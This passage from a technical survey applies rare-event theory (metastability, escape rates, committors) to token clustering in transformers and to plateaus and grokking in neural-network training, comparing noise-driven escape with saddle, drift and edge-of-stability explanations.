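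Real attention also uses three learned matrices. The *query* and *key* matrices determine which tokens attend to which, and the *value* matrix transforms what the tokens pass on. The basic model replaces all three with the identity, applies the same rule at every depth and omits the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately.

*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) reviews proofs that, from almost every starting arrangement in three or more dimensions, all tokens in this model eventually merge into one point. This would erase the differences between tokens, so the useful question is how long they stay apart.

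The tokens first gather into several clusters. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of Meta-Stable Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models*, study a close variant of the model in which many tokens start at random positions on a circle. They prove that small irregularities grow into a regular pattern, with about √β peaks when β is large. In their simulations, each peak then contracts into a cluster.

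### How long the clusters last

Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, assume that the tokens start in groups that are narrow compared with the distances between them. They prove that each group first contracts until its tokens are exponentially close together. No token then leaves the neighbourhood of its group before a time T₂, where

T₂ ≥ (ε/n) exp((1 − α)β).

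Here n is the number of tokens, ε measures the width of the groups, and α is the greatest possible similarity between tokens in different groups while they stay in their neighbourhoods.

The bound follows from how weakly the groups attract each other. Every token has a similarity of 1 with itself, so it gives a token in another group a weight of at most exp(−(1 − α)β). The other tokens in a group cannot pull its outermost token further out, so that token drifts outwards at a speed of at most n exp(−(1 − α)β), and it has to cover a distance ε.

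For example, with ten tokens in two groups at right angles and ε = 0.01, α is about 0.39. The groups last at least 200 units of time at β = 20, and at least 40 million at β = 40.

Geshkovski and colleagues also simulated five tokens on a circle with β = 4 and random starting positions. Two groups formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356. One unit of time corresponds roughly to one layer, because each layer adds its update in a single step of size 1. A network with 6 layers would therefore end before the groups formed, and one with 100 layers would end long before they broke up.

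Within a fixed depth, the fast motion can finish while the slow motion has barely begun. This is time-scale separation, but nobody can measure a residence time if every run ends before the exit. Bruno and colleagues likewise consider the intermediate clusters more relevant to real transformers than the final merger, which would take too many layers to reach.

Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, reach a similar result with separate layers instead of continuous time. They let the number of dimensions grow with the number of tokens N. For small clusters, the lifetime grows as

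exp(β √N Δ) / N,

where Δ is the smallest gap between a token's similarity to its own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. Their simulations with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens agree with this formula.

The clusters can therefore always merge if the number of tokens is fixed and depth is unlimited, but they never merge if depth is fixed and the number of tokens keeps growing. A long text in a real network seems closer to the second case. However, a trained model's number of dimensions doesn't grow with the text, and Gao and colleagues do not expect their result to hold in the same form under that condition.

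### Mergers in order of similarity

When β is large, two clusters with similarity s take time of order exp(β(1 − s)) to merge. At β = 20, this is about 55 units for s = 0.8 and about 22,000 for s = 0.5. Rigollet reviews a proof that, as β grows without limit, the closest pair merges before any other cluster has moved noticeably.

The model has an energy that rises as tokens come together. Plotted against suitably rescaled time, this energy forms a staircase, with long flat stretches and a jump at each merger. Geshkovski and colleagues proved this for specially arranged tokens on a circle, in a modified model that fuses tokens once they are very close. The original model is harder to analyse for ordinary starting positions because the groups may no longer be well separated after the first merger.

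### Slow drift without a barrier

The exponential lifetime resembles Kramers' law, with (1 − α)β in place of the barrier height divided by the noise. But the clusters have no barrier to cross. They stay apart for a long time only because they attract each other very weakly. If a token moves slightly away from its cluster, the other tokens in the cluster pull it back, but nothing pushes two clusters apart again once they have drifted closer.

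Exits by drift are not memoryless. In the simulation by Geshkovski and colleagues, groups that have lasted 300 units have about 56 units left, and every run from the same start gives the same exit time. The parallel replica method would greatly overestimate the wait here. If 100 copies started at time 300, all of them would leave about 56 units later, and the method would report a wait of about 5,600 units.

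Pooling inputs can hide this regularity. Suppose β = 20 and 1 − s for the closest pair is spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 across inputs. Lifetimes then range from about 55 to 163,000 units, and the share of inputs whose clusters are still separate falls by 29 percentage points with each tenfold increase in depth. The chance of a merger at the next step seems to fall with time, as in a self-reinforcing repetition loop, although each input's lifetime is exactly determined.

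Noise could in principle add real escapes. Rigollet describes the quantitative theory of the noisy model as largely open, and Farid's survey found no study of noise-driven escape over depth. Gao and colleagues did test a single disturbance, displacing the tokens of one large cluster by random amounts of size ε and then running the layers without further noise. The cluster re-formed when βε² was small and broke into many small clusters when βε² was large. For a given size of disturbance, the probability that the cluster re-forms would be a graded committor like the one in the last row of the toy table.

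### Causal attention and the loss of symmetry

In language models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. Under this restriction, the tokens no longer follow the slope of a single energy, which earlier convergence proofs relied on. In *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024) nevertheless prove that almost every starting arrangement leads to a single cluster, for any query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity. The first token attends only to itself, so it stays still and the others end up at its position.

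Long-lived clusters appear here too. In a simulation of 200 tokens on a circle with β = 64, seven clusters had formed by time 150 and hardly moved until at least time 500. Theory predicts roughly √64 = 8 clusters.

Karagodin and colleagues prove part of this behaviour. A token that starts far enough from all earlier tokens barely moves for a long time. By their bound, if β = 64 and the tenth token starts at least 45 degrees from the first nine, it moves less than 4 degrees in 1,700 units of time. Such tokens could act as cluster centres, but no one has proved that they attract the others before drifting away themselves.

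The energy also disappears when the learned matrices lack a certain symmetry. On a sphere, the standard argument requires the combined query–key matrix to be symmetric and equal to the value matrix. Mireles James (2026) points out in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* that training does not impose this condition, so we should expect trained matrices to violate it.

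For this case, he studies three tokens on an ellipse, with matrices that stay constant over depth. If the value matrix has complex eigenvalues a ± iκ, three tokens at the same position travel around the ellipse forever, with period 2π/κ. With eigenvalues 1 ± i, the period is about 6.3 units, and small differences between the tokens shrink to 0.2% of their original size in that time. The tokens therefore still form a cluster, but it keeps moving. A coordinate for such a system would have to include the cluster's position on the ellipse.

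In other cases, Mireles James found strong numerical evidence of chaos, in which small differences between starting positions grow exponentially. In a system of 60 tokens, 26 of the 40 growth rates he computed were above 0.01 per unit of time. At a rate of 0.01, a difference would grow by a factor of only 2.7 in 100 units, so a network might end before the chaos had much effect.

These results show that tokens may never settle down if the matrices are not designed to make them settle. But the results come from small artificial systems, so they do not show that trained networks have cycles or chaos. Tokens can also settle without an energy function, as the convergence proof for causal attention shows.

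### What training changes

A trained network has different weights in each layer, so a cluster that is stable under one layer's rule may break up under the next. The placement of normalisation also affects how quickly tokens become similar. Rigollet compares two common arrangements, assuming that all pairs of tokens are equally similar. If normalisation comes after attention, the gap between the tokens' similarity and 1 eventually shrinks like exp(−2t). If it comes before attention, as in the GPT and LLaMA models, the gap shrinks only like 1/t². Ignoring constants, the gap reaches 0.0001 after about 5 units of t in the first arrangement and 100 in the second.

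The second arrangement is slower because the vectors grow longer from layer to layer, so each update changes their direction less. A decay like 1/t² keeps slowing down, so it has no fixed relaxation time, unlike an exponential decay. Even the contraction of a single cluster may then have no fixed time scale to compare with the drift between clusters.

Farid tested how well the particle picture describes GPT-2, which has 12 layers. He scaled all token vectors to length 1 and measured the length of their average. This length, the alignment, is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and small if they are widely spread. The values are averages over 20 prompts.

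| GPT-2 | Alignment at the start | Alignment over the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.19 | Rises to 0.80 |
| Trained weights | 0.81 | Stays between 0.76 and 0.87 |

With random weights, the tokens become more aligned with each other in deeper layers, as the particle model predicts. In the trained network, they are already well aligned when they enter the first layer, and their alignment changes little after that. Farid suggests that the parts the particle model leaves out, such as the learned matrices and the feed-forward layers, may work against further alignment, but he has not tested this. The random network also had feed-forward layers and different weights in each layer, so their presence alone cannot explain the difference.

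The measurement is evidence against a gradual merger across the layers of trained GPT-2. It doesn't show whether the tokens form several clusters, because an alignment of 0.81 could come from two tight clusters of equal size, 72 degrees apart, or from a single broad cone of vectors. Telling these apart requires tracking the similarity between individual pairs of tokens from layer to layer.

A second experiment by Farid bears on whether fast directions stay fast. He followed two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, through training and measured how much each layer stretched a tiny disturbance in the layer's most sensitive direction. In Pythia-70M, the typical stretch per layer, relative to the growth of the vectors, rose from about 2 to about 10.

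The network as a whole became only slightly more sensitive, because successive layers stretched different directions. If they all stretched the same direction, the logarithm of the total stretch would equal the sum of the layers' logarithms. The measured value fell during training from 67% to 36% of that sum in Pythia-70M, and from 52% to 22% in Pythia-160M. So the directions that change quickly in one layer poorly predict those that do in the next, which makes it harder to divide the motion into fast and slow parts. The experiment used only eight prompts of 16 tokens each, and larger models may behave differently.

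### Networks that reuse one block

Some networks apply the same block of weights many times. The rule of motion then stays the same from layer to layer, which restores one of the missing assumptions. An experimenter can also keep applying the block until a slow change has time to occur.

Repeating the same block also makes relaxation times meaningful. Near a resting state, the block multiplies each pattern of small displacements by its own factor, which is the same on every pass. That factor can be converted into a time scale, just as an eigenvalue of a transition matrix can. An ordinary network has no single set of factors, because each layer would have its own.

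ALBERT, a language model that reuses one block, provides some evidence of clustering. Rigollet reproduces histograms of the similarities between its tokens at layers 0, 5, 30 and 48, and the values become steadily more concentrated near 1. The model, ALBERT XLarge, normally applies its block 24 times, so the histograms for layers 30 and 48 are from beyond its usual depth.

The histograms fit the particle picture better than trained GPT-2 does, but they do not establish long-lived clusters. Five tight clusters of equal size would put about a fifth of all pairs near 1, and a complete merger would put all of them there. Four snapshots are also too few to show a plateau followed by a jump. Attraction is only part of what the block does. Karagodin and colleagues found that some of ALBERT's value matrices have a negative largest eigenvalue, which in their model makes tokens repel each other.

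Reusing a block does not make the passage random, although an experimenter could start the repeated passes from a randomly drawn vector.

In a long run of such a network, the vectors might settle permanently, leaving no exit time to measure, or they might circulate, as in Mireles James's example. The network would have a metastable state in depth only if the vectors stayed nearly still for many passes and then moved to a different arrangement. Even then, the move would come after the same number of passes in every run from the same start, so an escape rate would describe variation across inputs and starting vectors rather than chance events inside the network.

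## Does noise carry training over barriers at a steady rate?

Training has a source of randomness that the pass through the layers lacks, because each step computes the gradient from a randomly drawn minibatch. If this noise acts like heat, a network could stay in one valley of the loss for a long time and then cross into another at a constant rate, as Farid's particle does. For this to happen, the noise must have a suitable strength, and that strength must stay about the same throughout the run.

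### Learning rate over batch size as a temperature

*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) is gradient descent with minibatches. Each step follows the gradient on all the data plus a random error ξ:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η∇L(θ(k)) + η ξ(k).

When the batch is a small part of the dataset, averaging over B examples gives ξ a variance of σ²/B, where σ² is the variance of the gradient between single examples. A small step moves the weights about as far as sliding downhill for a time η would, so one unit of time contains 1/η steps. Each step adds η²σ²/B to the variance of the weights, which makes ησ²/B per unit of time. For small steps, SGD therefore behaves like the diffusion

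dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ησ²/B) dW.

This is the equation of Farid's particle with ε = ησ²/(2B), so the learning rate divided by the batch size acts as a temperature. Doubling the learning rate raises this temperature as much as halving the batch size does. The noise vanishes when the batch contains all the data.

### Three laws for the waiting time

If σ is the same everywhere, Kramers' law applies. The escape rate is proportional to exp(−ΔL/T), where ΔL is the height of the barrier above the valley floor and T is the temperature ησ²/(2B).

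Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, argue that the noise is not the same everywhere. With a squared-error loss, each example's gradient is its error times the slope of the network's output, so the variance of the gradients grows with the average squared error, and hence with the loss. In two image classifiers, they found the noise roughly proportional to the loss late in training. This changes the escape rate to

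κ ≈ √(h |h_s|)/(2π) × [L(saddle)/L(minimum)]^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2).

A *saddle* is a point where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, like the top of a mountain pass. The curvature along the escape path is h at the minimum and h_s at the saddle, and the minimum is sharply curved in n directions.

The escape rate depends on the ratio of the loss at the top of the barrier to the loss at the minimum, whereas in Kramers' law it depends on their difference. Suppose two minima have losses of 0.1 and 0.01, both lie behind barriers 0.1 high, and the rate is proportional to the ratio raised to the power −5. The ratios are 2 and 11, so escape from the lower minimum is about 5,000 times slower. The network never escapes from a minimum with zero loss, because there is no noise there.

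It is hard to tell when a real network crosses a barrier, so Mori and colleagues timed how long the loss took to rise above a threshold. They trained a small network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Once the loss levelled off, they changed the learning rate and batch size and averaged 100 runs for each threshold. The times followed the predicted power law with n set to 9, close to the value of about 10 estimated from the measured curvatures. This supports their account of fluctuations inside a valley, but the experiment didn't measure escapes into another valley.

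In both laws, the logarithm of the wait rises linearly with B/η, so plotting it against B/η cannot distinguish them. Both get memoryless exits by assuming that the weights settle into a quasi-stationary distribution before they leave.

Gaussian noise rarely produces a large kick, so the weights must climb a barrier in many small steps. Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues (2019), in *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, consider *heavy-tailed* noise, in which the probability of a kick larger than u falls only like u^−α, with α below 2. A single kick can then carry the weights out of a valley. In one dimension, the mean exit time is about

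(α/2) (a/ε)^α,

where a is the distance from the minimum to the edge of the valley and ε here is the size of the heavy-tailed noise. The depth of the valley does not matter. With α = 1.5, doubling the width makes the wait 2.8 times as long. Exits are still nearly memoryless. The formula comes from earlier work on continuous time, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that SGD with small enough steps has nearly the same exit probabilities.

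The tail cannot go on forever, because a finite dataset has a finite number of minibatches. Engineers also often *clip* gradients, which caps the length of a step. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, analyse heavy-tailed noise with such a cap. Leaving a valley now takes at least J large kicks, where J depends on the cap and the width of the valley, and the number of steps needed is of order

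1/η^(J(α − 1) + 1).

With α = 1.5 and η = 0.01, this gives about 1,000 steps to leave a valley that takes one kick to escape, 10,000 for two kicks and 100,000 for three, ignoring constants. The gaps widen as the learning rate shrinks. As the learning rate approaches zero, a long run spends almost all its time in the widest minima and jumps between them as a Markov chain. In a simulated landscape with four minima, the process hardly ever visited the two narrow ones.

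This is the closest that the theory of training comes to a chemist's Markov state model. However, the proof is for vanishingly small learning rates, and Wang and Rhee's proposed training method adds heavy-tailed noise before clipping it, so their result does not show that ordinary training avoids narrow minima for this reason.

Training can also end before any escape. In *Convergence, Sticking and Escape*, Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues (2025) study how many steps one-dimensional SGD needs to settle at the bottom of the valley where it started. If the noise has finite variance, SGD settles there when the number of steps is much larger than 1/η and much smaller than 1/η², which for η = 0.001 means between a thousand and a million. With heavy tails and α = 1.5, the upper limit drops to about 30,000. They also show that a run that starts close to a local maximum can linger there, and it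 would seem trapped even though it is not in a valley.

### Grokking as an escape

Grokking, the late jump in accuracy on unseen examples, looks like an escape from a long-lived state. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that the network is trapped in a valley where it has learned only part of the task, until noise lets it escape.

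They test this on a *linear network*, which multiplies its input by three weight matrices in a row and whose loss they can calculate exactly. The data contain two patterns, one slightly weaker than the other, and the loss includes a penalty of strength β on large weights. If a pattern has strength s in the data and the network has learned it with strength λ, its share of the loss is

½(λ − s)² + (3β/2) λ^(2/3).

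Near λ = 0, the penalty rises faster than the error falls. For a range of β, the loss therefore has one minimum where the network ignores the pattern and another where it has learned the pattern, with a barrier between them.

Ersoy and Wiesner trapped the network by training it with a penalty just high enough to make it drop the weaker pattern, then lowering the penalty. The network stayed trapped for about 5,500 *epochs* (passes through the training data), while a network with random initial weights learned both patterns in about 10. They got a curve more like ordinary grokking when they started in the trapped state with only 25 training examples and a much smaller penalty. The errors on the training data and on unseen data levelled off at different values for about 1,500 epochs, and then the error on unseen data fell sharply.

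They tested the escape law in the first setting, at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005 with 50 runs each. The logarithm of the average wait was nearly linear in B/η (R² = 0.991). If the waits had followed a power of the learning rate, the same linear fit at these five rates would give an R² of only about 0.91, so the result favours an exponential law.

Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The batch size was 64 throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a larger batch lengthens the wait. The paper gives only average waits, although 50 runs per setting would be enough to check whether the waits are exponentially distributed.

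The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculate. They attribute the difference to the many directions around the escape path, but in Kramers' formula these affect the factor in front of the exponential, not the slope. The calculated value also looks wrong. With their stated β = 0.32 and s = 0.8, the formula above gives a barrier of 0.028 and a lower loss for the trapped state (0.320) than for the state the network escapes to (0.340). Either the formula or the stated settings therefore do not describe the network they trained.

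In the run with the 1,500-epoch plateau, the listed batch size of 64 is larger than the training set of 25 examples. If each step used all 25, there was no minibatch noise, and something else ended the plateau.

### Plateaus that need no noise

A network can spend a long time near a saddle even when there is no barrier to cross. Suppose its displacement in the downhill direction grows by 1% per step. Growing from a millionth to 1 takes about 1,390 steps, and starting ten times further out shortens the wait by only about 230 steps. The wait is predictable, and noise affects it mainly by changing the initial displacement. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes the grokking plateau as a saddle that the network cannot leave without *weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In all three runs without weight decay, accuracy on unseen data stayed at about 1%. *Towards Worst-Case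 Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) cautions that describing learning as a series of moves between saddles applies best to early training and simple settings.

A vanished resting point can also leave a slow region behind. The standard example, which *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) uses as a toy model, is

dx/dt = r + x².

When r is negative, there are two resting points, one of them stable. They merge and disappear as r rises through zero, but motion remains slow where they used to be. Passing through takes π/√r units of time, which is about 31 for r = 0.01 and 314 for r = 0.0001. *A ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) links these slow regions, called "ghosts", to sudden improvements in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The ghosts in that paper seem to form in the network's activity, so they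 are only an indirect model of slow regions in the space of weights. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) finds a related slowdown in the weights of a simple classifier, where gradient descent stays for a long time near an almost stable solution because the loss there is nearly flat in some directions.

Weight decay may also end the plateau by steady drift, as it shrinks the large weights that a memorising network relies on. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay) and tests this by lowering the learning rate in four stages.

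| Change in learning rate | Predicted increase in the wait | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 to 0.001 | 2× | 2.10× |
| 0.001 to 0.0005 | 2× | 3.00× |
| 0.0005 to 0.0002 | 2.5× | 6.76× |
| 0.0002 to 0.0001 | 2× | 2.81× |

The waits grow faster than the drift law predicts, but they don't fit exponential escape either. The last reduction in η adds the most to 1/η, so under exponential escape it should have lengthened the wait by the largest factor, but it didn't.

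Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, attribute the delay to models memorising the examples faster than they learn the underlying rule. They measured how long small transformers take to learn modular division and to memorise an equal amount of random data. Modular division reverses multiplication in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. With the prime 7, for example, 6 divided by 4 is 5, because 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Small models learned the rule before they could have memorised the examples, so there was no delay. Grokking began at roughly the model size where memorising became faster than learning the rule. This explains why there is a plateau but leaves open whether it ends by chance.

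### The edge of stability

Full-batch gradient descent can keep the weights moving without noise. Along a direction with curvature h, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the weights jump back and forth across the minimum, landing farther away each time. For η = 0.01 the limit is 200, and at a curvature of 210 the distance grows by 10% per step.

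At practical step sizes, gradient descent tends to operate close to this limit, which researchers call the *edge of stability*. In a small transformer, Farid found several curvatures 5% to 14% above the limit, while the curvature along the step taken was equal to it. Training neither diverged nor settled at a fixed point, so there was no resting minimum from which to measure a barrier. The diffusion model leaves out this behaviour because it assumes small steps.

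Farid also studied how the oscillation changes from regular alternation to irregular motion as the learning rate rises. If irregular motion amplifies small differences, full-batch runs could leave their plateaus at very different times. A wide spread of waiting times is therefore not enough to show that minibatch noise caused the escapes.

### Spread across seeds and the effect of batch size

To distinguish the explanations, one can start many runs from the same weights, each with a different *seed* (here, the random number that sets the order of the data), then repeat the experiment with larger batches.

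| | Noise-driven escape | Saddle, ghost or steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the wait | About equal to the mean | A small fraction of the mean |
| Mean wait in steps with larger batches | Grows exponentially | Changes little |
| Full batch | The network stays trapped | The network still leaves |

Every run should start from the same initial weights, since runs that start from different weights may have different barriers to cross. Waiting times should be measured in steps, not epochs, because an epoch contains fewer steps when the batch is larger.

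Grokking does not require minibatch noise. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic with the full batch, and 297 of the 356 completed runs grokked. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) also reports full-batch grokking in a network that classifies states of a model magnet.

Kataria repeated ten settings with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of the mean, and never more than 18%. If grokking followed a single exponentially distributed wait, the figure would be about 100%. A series of such waits would vary less relative to its mean, but it would take about 150 waits with equal means to bring the figure down to 8%. The seeds changed the initial weights, so the result doesn't show how much variation minibatch noise would add.

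As the drift accounts suggest, the weights also shrank throughout the plateau in 14 runs that Kataria followed, to a median of 42% of their size when it began. But halving the learning rate made the wait only about 1.4 times as long. The drift law predicts a larger increase, and exponential escape over a high barrier would produce a far larger one.

In *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) trained a small recurrent network at different batch sizes to recall paired items from a noisy sequence. The network's accuracy stays at chance for hundreds or thousands of steps and then rises sharply. In 120 runs with batches of 4 to 64, doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate made escape from this plateau about three times as likely per step. If noise drove the escape, doubling the batch size should make it less likely, because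 larger batches reduce gradient noise.

The network in that experiment saw new data at every step and had nothing to memorise, so this was not grokking in the usual sense. The experiment includes only 45 escapes. Batch size can also matter for reasons other than noise. *A Stochastic–Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) derives a wait that is set mainly by weight decay and would remain if the noise were zero. With an optimiser that rescales its steps as Adam does, a larger batch size B shortens this wait roughly in proportion to 1/√B.

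Together, these results count against minibatch noise as the general cause of grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that the term "grokking" may cover several mechanisms. Noise could still free a network from a valley like the one they built, and repeating their 50 runs at several batch sizes would test this.

### A temperature that changes during the run

Even where noise drives escapes, the escape rate is steady only if the temperature is constant. Most training schedules lower the learning rate over time, and halving the learning rate halves the temperature. If a barrier is initially five times the temperature, this halving changes a factor in the escape rate from e^−5 to e^−10, so the rate falls by a factor of about 148. The wait in steps becomes about 297 times as long, because each step also covers half as much time. The other laws are less sensitive to this change.

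| Escape law | Example | Increase in the wait, in steps, when the learning rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential in barrier height | Barrier five times the temperature | 297× |
| Power of the loss ratio | Ratio of 2, B/(ηh) = 5 | 64× |
| Heavy tails | α = 1.5 | 2.8× |
| Heavy tails with a cap | α = 1.5, two kicks needed | 4× |

Suppose the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the run, and the barrier is five times the temperature at the start. Under the exponential law, the expected number of escapes is about 13% of what it would be if the learning rate stayed at its starting value, and 97% of them fall in the first third of the run. A survival curve would flatten, as it does for a self-reinforcing repetition loop, even though the valley never changed.

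Learning-rate schedules can have a large effect even when noise does not end the plateau. In the recall task, Aquino-Michaels lengthened the learning-rate decay from 2,000 steps to 4,000. By step 2,000, 11 of 16 runs had solved the task, compared with 3 of 16 under the original schedule. A comparison of two networks after a fixed number of steps may therefore reflect how well the schedule suits each network.

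The temperature can also fall at a fixed learning rate. If the noise is proportional to the loss, as Mori and colleagues found late in training, it weakens as the loss falls. A change in the training data changes the loss function, so it can raise, lower or remove a barrier.

The order of the data, like the optimiser's running averages, makes each step depend on earlier ones. Most training uses each example once per epoch, so the examples already seen determine which ones remain. The chance of escape therefore depends on the weights, the optimiser's averages, the position in the epoch and the step number.

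### Branching a run from a checkpoint

One can estimate a committor in training much as for text. One makes several copies of a *checkpoint*, a saved state of the run, and continues each with a different data order. The fraction of copies that reach outcome B before A estimates the checkpoint's committor under the remaining schedule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term "forked-run experiments" for designs that branch a run and vary a single factor.

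The best-known example is the work of Frankle and colleagues (2020), which *Model Merging* (2026) summarises. They trained two copies of a network with different data orders and then measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)].

If the final losses are 0.10 and 0.12 and the loss halfway between the two networks' weights is 0.50, the barrier is at least 0.39. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks are *linearly mode connected*. For standard image classifiers, copies that split at the very start of training usually ended up with a barrier between them, but copies that split somewhat later in early training did not.

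This suggests that noise rarely carries these networks over barriers later in training. If crossings were common, copies that split late would often end up in disconnected regions. This fits Dudukalov and colleagues' result that SGD can settle in its first valley and stay there for the rest of the run.

Linear connectivity shows whether two copies agree but not which outcome they reached, so it doesn't measure the committor. If a checkpoint leads to B with probability 0.9 and to A with probability 0.1, its two copies agree as often as they would with those probabilities reversed. Estimating the committor requires defining B in advance, for example as reaching 95% accuracy on unseen data within 10,000 more steps. Even when there is a barrier on the straight line between two networks, the loss may stay low along a curved path between them.

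*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) shows that another kind of barrier may not appear in the loss. When copies of an image classifier split later in training, the loss varied less along the line between them, but the curvature still varied considerably. A low-loss path can therefore pass through a narrow stretch that noise makes hard to cross, which the paper calls an entropic barrier.

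Other experiments test what makes the copies diverge. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) keeps the training noise the same and changes the data. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) separates the effect of random noise from instability that occurs even in deterministic training. If tiny differences in the weights grow by themselves, copies can reach different outcomes even with the same data order. In that case, a graded committor measures sensitivity to the starting point.

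*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) offers a possible rare-event coordinate. Copies that stayed linearly connected had similar leading directions in their weight matrices. Copies from different original runs did not, even when they split at the same time and saw the data in the same order. If these directions settle when the outcome does, their stability might show how committed a run is to that outcome. Testing this would require committors for many checkpoints with similar stability.

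Branching can also test whether escape is memoryless, as resampling a text shortly before it switches does. Suppose a run leaves its grokking plateau at epoch 1,500, and someone branches it at epochs 500 and 1,400. If escape is memoryless, copies from both checkpoints will have the same average wait, whereas steady drift would give waits of about 1,000 and 100 epochs. The copies must keep the optimiser's averages and the same learning rate, or the restart itself could change the wait. Ersoy and Wiesner's network has only 170 parameters, so running hundreds of copies would take little compute.

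## Can the committor be extended to memory and changing dynamics?

The committor is well defined for the full text of a context, and for a complete training checkpoint with its remaining schedule. It fails when we replace the full state with a few numbers or assume that the rules never change. Chemists and climate scientists take the same shortcuts and have ways to correct for them. Whether memory and changing rules make rare-event theory unusable for neural networks, or only its simplest form, depends on how hard those corrections are to apply.

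### Four repairs for missing memory

In the one-door chain, the process can cross between basins only from the state next to the door. This chain is small enough to compare the repairs exactly. With a door probability of 0.4 and only the basin recorded, a Markov chain fitted to single steps gives a slowest time scale of 1.96 steps instead of the true 5.09. The table shows what each repair would give with unlimited data.

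| Repair | Steps each observation must span | Estimated time scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.96 |
| Remember one earlier label | 2 | 3.89 |
| Remember two earlier labels | 3 | 4.72 |
| Lengthen the lag | 10 | 4.48 |
| Memory kernel, one correction | 2 | 4.48 |
| Memory kernel, two corrections | 3 | 5.01 |
| Hidden-state model with four states | Whole sequences | 5.09 |

Remembering an earlier label helps because a process that has just crossed must be next to the boundary between the basins. It has a 40% chance of crossing back, while a process that has just stayed in its basin has a 15% chance of crossing. But with two labels, each extra one remembered doubles the number of states. With the four types of reasoning step that Chang and colleagues used, remembering five earlier steps would give 4,096 states, each with its own transition probabilities to estimate. Lorpaiboon, Guo and colleagues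 (2023), in *Accurate estimates of dynamical statistics using memory*, point out that adding history increases the number of variables and so loses some of the benefit of a compressed description. For text, keeping all the history would make the state the full context.

### When a long lag hides the event

A longer lag gives the omitted variables time to settle, but it also hides what happens between observations. For example, the man who walks between home (A) and the bar (B) by tossing a fair coin might keep walking after he arrives. At either end, he stays put or steps back with probability 1/2 each. His committor at corner 3, next to the bar, is 0.75.

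Suppose someone records his position only at every second step. Half of his walks from corner 3 reach the bar on the first step, but half of those are back at corner 3 by the second, so their visits to the bar are missing from the record. The averaging rule applied to this record gives 0.67 for corner 3. With a very long lag it gives 0.5 at every corner, because his position no longer depends on where he started. A lag is too long once the process can often reach A or B and leave again between observations.

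Dinner and Weare's remedy, which ends each path when it first reaches an outcome, restores the value of 0.75 at every lag. *An exact multiple-time-step variational formulation for the committor and the transition rate* applies it to a common method for learning committors, which otherwise has this flaw at any lag longer than one step. The remedy requires a record of the steps within each lag. As the lag grows, more paths reach an outcome, and the method approaches direct counting. Missing memory then causes less error, but the method needs longer trajectories.

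### Fitting hidden states

A *hidden Markov model* treats the visible labels as the output of a hidden Markov process, like those on which X trained small transformers. Noé and colleagues' proof that such a model can be exact applies only to metastable systems with fast crossings. Fitting the model is also harder than counting transitions. The fit can have several local optima, so the result depends on the starting guess, which Noé and colleagues take from an ordinary Markov state model. The lag must still be two or three times the time scale of the slowest motion that the model leaves out.

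Once someone has fitted the model, the committor for an observer is an average over the hidden states,

q = Σ_i b_i q_i,

where q_i is the committor of hidden state i and b_i is the observer's belief in that state, given the record so far. In the earlier example of a middle state that a process can enter from either side, b_i would be the probability, judged from the run's own record, that it entered from each side.

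### Keeping a memory kernel

The fourth repair measures how strongly the past still matters, without identifying what is hidden. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) describes an exact division of the motion of a reduced set of variables into three parts. One depends on their current values, one on their history, and one on the variables left out. A *generalised master equation* covers the first two. In the form that *Relative Entropy Revivals Caused by Memory-Induced Loss of Divisibility* (2026) gives,

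dP_i(t)/dt = Σ_j ∫₀ᵗ K_ij(t − s) P_j(s) ds.

P_i(t) is the probability of state i at time t, and the *memory kernel* K sets how much the situation at an earlier time s influences the present. If K acts only at zero delay, the process is Markovian.

For the one-door chain, the equation is simple enough to write out. Start the process at random in one basin, and let D_n be the probability that it is in that basin after n steps minus the probability that it is in the other. Then

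D_{n+1} = 0.6 D_n + 0.16 D_{n−1} + 0.016 D_{n−2} + …

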